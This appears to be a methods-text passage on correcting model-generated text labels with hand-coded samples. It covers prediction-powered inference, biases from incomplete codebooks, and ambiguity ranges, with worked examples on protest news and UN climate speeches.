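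Human labels are unbiased but expensive, and model labels are the reverse. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine them by using a small hand-coded sample to measure the model's bias and then subtracting it. They wrote the method for any machine-learning system, with examples from protein research and astronomy, and it extends a technique from survey sampling. For an average or a share, the estimate is

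estimate = (1/N) Σ f(X<sub>i</sub>) − (1/n) Σ (f(X<sub>j</sub>) − Y<sub>j</sub>)

The first sum runs over N texts that only the model has labelled, and f(X) is the model's label, 1 for yes and 0 for no. The second runs over n texts that people have labelled as well, and Y is the human label. The second term, called the rectifier, is the amount by which the model overcounts. The 95% margin of error is

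margin = 1.96 × √(σ²<sub>f−Y</sub>/n + σ²<sub>f</sub>/N)

where σ²<sub>f−Y</sub> is the variance of the model's errors and σ²<sub>f</sub> is the variance of its labels.

Suppose a model marks 30% of 10,000 news articles as reporting a protest, and a researcher hand-codes a random sample of 500 of them. In that sample, the model marks 32% and the researcher marks 24%, so the model overcounts by 8 percentage points. Subtracting 8 points from the original 30% gives a corrected estimate of 22%.

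The margin depends on the individual errors. If 10% of the 500 articles are false positives and 2% are false negatives, the error f − Y is +1 for 10% of the articles, −1 for 2% and 0 for the rest. Its variance is 0.12 − 0.08² = 0.1136. The variance of the model's labels is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21. The margin is therefore

1.96 × √(0.1136/500 + 0.21/10,000) ≈ 0.031

or 3.1 points. With the 500 hand-coded articles alone, the estimate would be 24% with a margin of 3.7 points. With the model's labels alone, it would be 30% with a margin of 0.9 points, which is the most precise of the three and the furthest from the truth.

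To get a margin of 3.1 points without the model, the researcher would have to hand-code about 735 articles. The model's 10,000 labels therefore reduce the margin as much as hand-coding about 235 more articles would. A more accurate model would help more, but a model's labels can also be no help at all. Suppose that 5% of articles report a protest and the model mislabels 5% of articles, with false positives and false negatives equally common. The variance of its errors is then 0.05, while the variance of the human labels is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The corrected estimate would have a slightly wider margin than one from the hand-coded articles alone. For rare categories, which are often the ones an expert cares about, the model must be very accurate before the correction saves any work.

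The method works however poor the model is, provided the hand-coded texts are a random sample of the collection and the researcher did not use them to develop the prompt. If the researcher had developed the prompt on those 500 articles, the model would make fewer mistakes on them than on the rest, and the correction would be too small. Halterman and Keith point out that a hand-coded text can be used for fine-tuning or for correction, but not for both.

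Baumann and colleagues tested two related corrections. The better one reduced the false positive rate to about 5% with 100 human labels. But the corrections could raise the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with mixing human and model labels uncorrected. That comparison somewhat overstates the drawback, since the uncorrected mixture misses few effects partly because so many differences come out as significant. Still, with 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone did better on average than any correction. Many of the models did poorly on many of the tasks, so their labels may have added little information.

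Halterman and Keith still recommend the combined approach because it saves time and money. They estimate that a researcher who relies on human labels spends a year getting a grant, six months on the codebook and six months on annotation. A researcher who uses the correction might spend two weeks on a definition, a day on hand-coding and $10 on the model.

### When the hand coders have the wrong definition

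Prediction-powered inference moves the model's estimate towards what the hand coders would have found if they had read everything. It can't correct for an incomplete codebook. Suppose that in the protest example the researcher meant to exclude riots, but the codebook doesn't mention violence, and riots make up 5 of the 22 percentage points. The right answer is then 17%, which lies outside the corrected interval of 18.9 to 25.1%. Hand-coding all 10,000 articles would remove the margin of error but leave the estimate at 22%.

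Halterman and Keith used generated data instead of real texts to simulate a harder version of this problem, in which a researcher wants to estimate the effect of protests on a later outcome, such as the vote against the government. In their simulation, about 14% of cases are peaceful protests and 5% are violent events. A peaceful protest raises the outcome by 1, and a violent event lowers it by 5. The complete codebook excludes violent events from protests, but the incomplete one doesn't mention violence, so everyone who uses that version labels violent events as protests.

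In each run, simulated experts labelled 1,000 cases, following their codebook perfectly, and a simulated model labelled 10,000 cases with the same codebook and some random errors. Halterman and Keith then applied design-based supervised learning, a correction for regressions that works on the same principle as the rectifier, and repeated the procedure 250 times. With the complete codebook, the estimates were unbiased, and fewer model errors made them more precise. With the incomplete codebook, the estimates were biased at every error rate, even near zero.

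With their settings, about 74.3% of the cases labelled "protest" under the incomplete codebook are peaceful and 25.7% are violent, so the average effect is 0.743 × 1 − 0.257 × 5, or about −0.54. The researcher would conclude that protests lower the outcome, although the peaceful protests in the theory raise it. A more accurate model would only make this wrong conclusion look more certain.

This result is large because Halterman and Keith gave violence a large effect of its own. If violent events had the same effect as peaceful protests, omitting the rule would not harm this regression, though it would still inflate the number of protests. An omitted rule does the most harm when the cases it covers also have a different effect in the analysis.

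The simulated experts also all read the incomplete codebook the same way. In practice, some coders would exclude riots and others wouldn't, and their low agreement would alert the researcher. The researcher would get no such warning if the coders all assumed the same everyday meaning, or if one person did all the hand-coding.

The correction depends entirely on the human labels, so the coders' definition matters more than the model's. If expert coders apply the complete definition and only the model has a vague one, the corrected estimate is still unbiased, though less precise. Halterman and Keith warn that the estimate is biased if the prompt contains the complete codebook but the coders have an incomplete one, because the correction then counts the model's right answers as errors.

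### Texts with more than one defensible label

Both corrections assume that every text has one right label. Nakamura and colleagues argue that some texts have none, even under a carefully revised codebook, and they propose reporting a range instead of a single estimate. A researcher marks each text as clear or ambiguous, counts all the ambiguous texts as "no" to get the lower end of the range, and then counts them all as "yes" to get the upper end:

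lower = (1/N) Σ (1 − A<sub>i</sub>) Y<sub>i</sub>

upper = lower + (1/N) Σ A<sub>i</sub>

Here A<sub>i</sub> is 1 if text i is ambiguous and 0 if it is clear, and Y<sub>i</sub> is the label of a clear text. The width of the range is the share of ambiguous texts.

In their review of UN speeches on climate change, 24 of 200 passages were ambiguous. Suppose that 30 of the other 176 treat climate change as a security issue. The share that do so is then between 15% (30/200) and 27% (54/200), depending on how the ambiguous passages are classified. Narrowing this 12-point range would require a clearer rule rather than more speeches, because about the same proportion of the new passages would be ambiguous.

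Checking thousands of passages for ambiguity by hand is impractical, so Nakamura and colleagues estimate the share of ambiguous passages from disagreement between models, then correct the estimate with a hand-checked sample, as in prediction-powered inference. For example, suppose models disagree strongly on 18% of all passages. In the hand-checked sample, they disagree strongly on 20%, but the reviewer finds only 12% ambiguous. Disagreement overestimates ambiguity by 8 percentage points in the sample, so the corrected estimate for all passages is 18 − 8 = 10%.

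Ambiguous texts leave a wider range of possible values for the difference between two groups than for either group's share, because they can count as "yes" in one group and "no" in the other. For example, 100 passages from the permanent members of the Security Council might include 20 clear cases of "yes" and 10 ambiguous ones, while 100 from small island states might include 14 clear cases and 12 ambiguous ones. The permanent members lead by 6 points if all the ambiguous passages count as "no", and by 4 if they all count as "yes". But if only the islands' ambiguous passages count as "yes", the islands lead by 6 points, and if only the permanent members' ambiguous passages count as "yes", the permanent members lead by 16.

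Nakamura and colleagues reanalysed a study by Arias of which countries present climate change as a security issue. They labelled 4,525 passages by the majority vote of seven open models and ran a regression with controls such as military spending and population. Both the plain model labels and a correction that assumed one right label per passage gave fairly precise estimates. The ambiguity range was much wider, and choosing different defensible labels for the ambiguous passages could reverse the sign of the estimated effect.

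The range depends on the reviewer's judgement of which passages are ambiguous. If the reviewer overlooks some, the range will be too narrow, so Nakamura and colleagues advise marking a passage as ambiguous whenever another label is defensible. In their application, one author made the final decisions. The method also doesn't replace a complete definition, because a reviewer who never considers violence won't mark riots as ambiguous.

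A single rule could produce a result near one end of the range, even though the end itself requires the ambiguous passages from one group to be labeled one way and those from the other group the opposite way. If small island states often warn about their survival without mentioning the Security Council, as the Maldives did, a decision on whether a speaker must mention it would change the labels of many of their passages but few of anyone else's.
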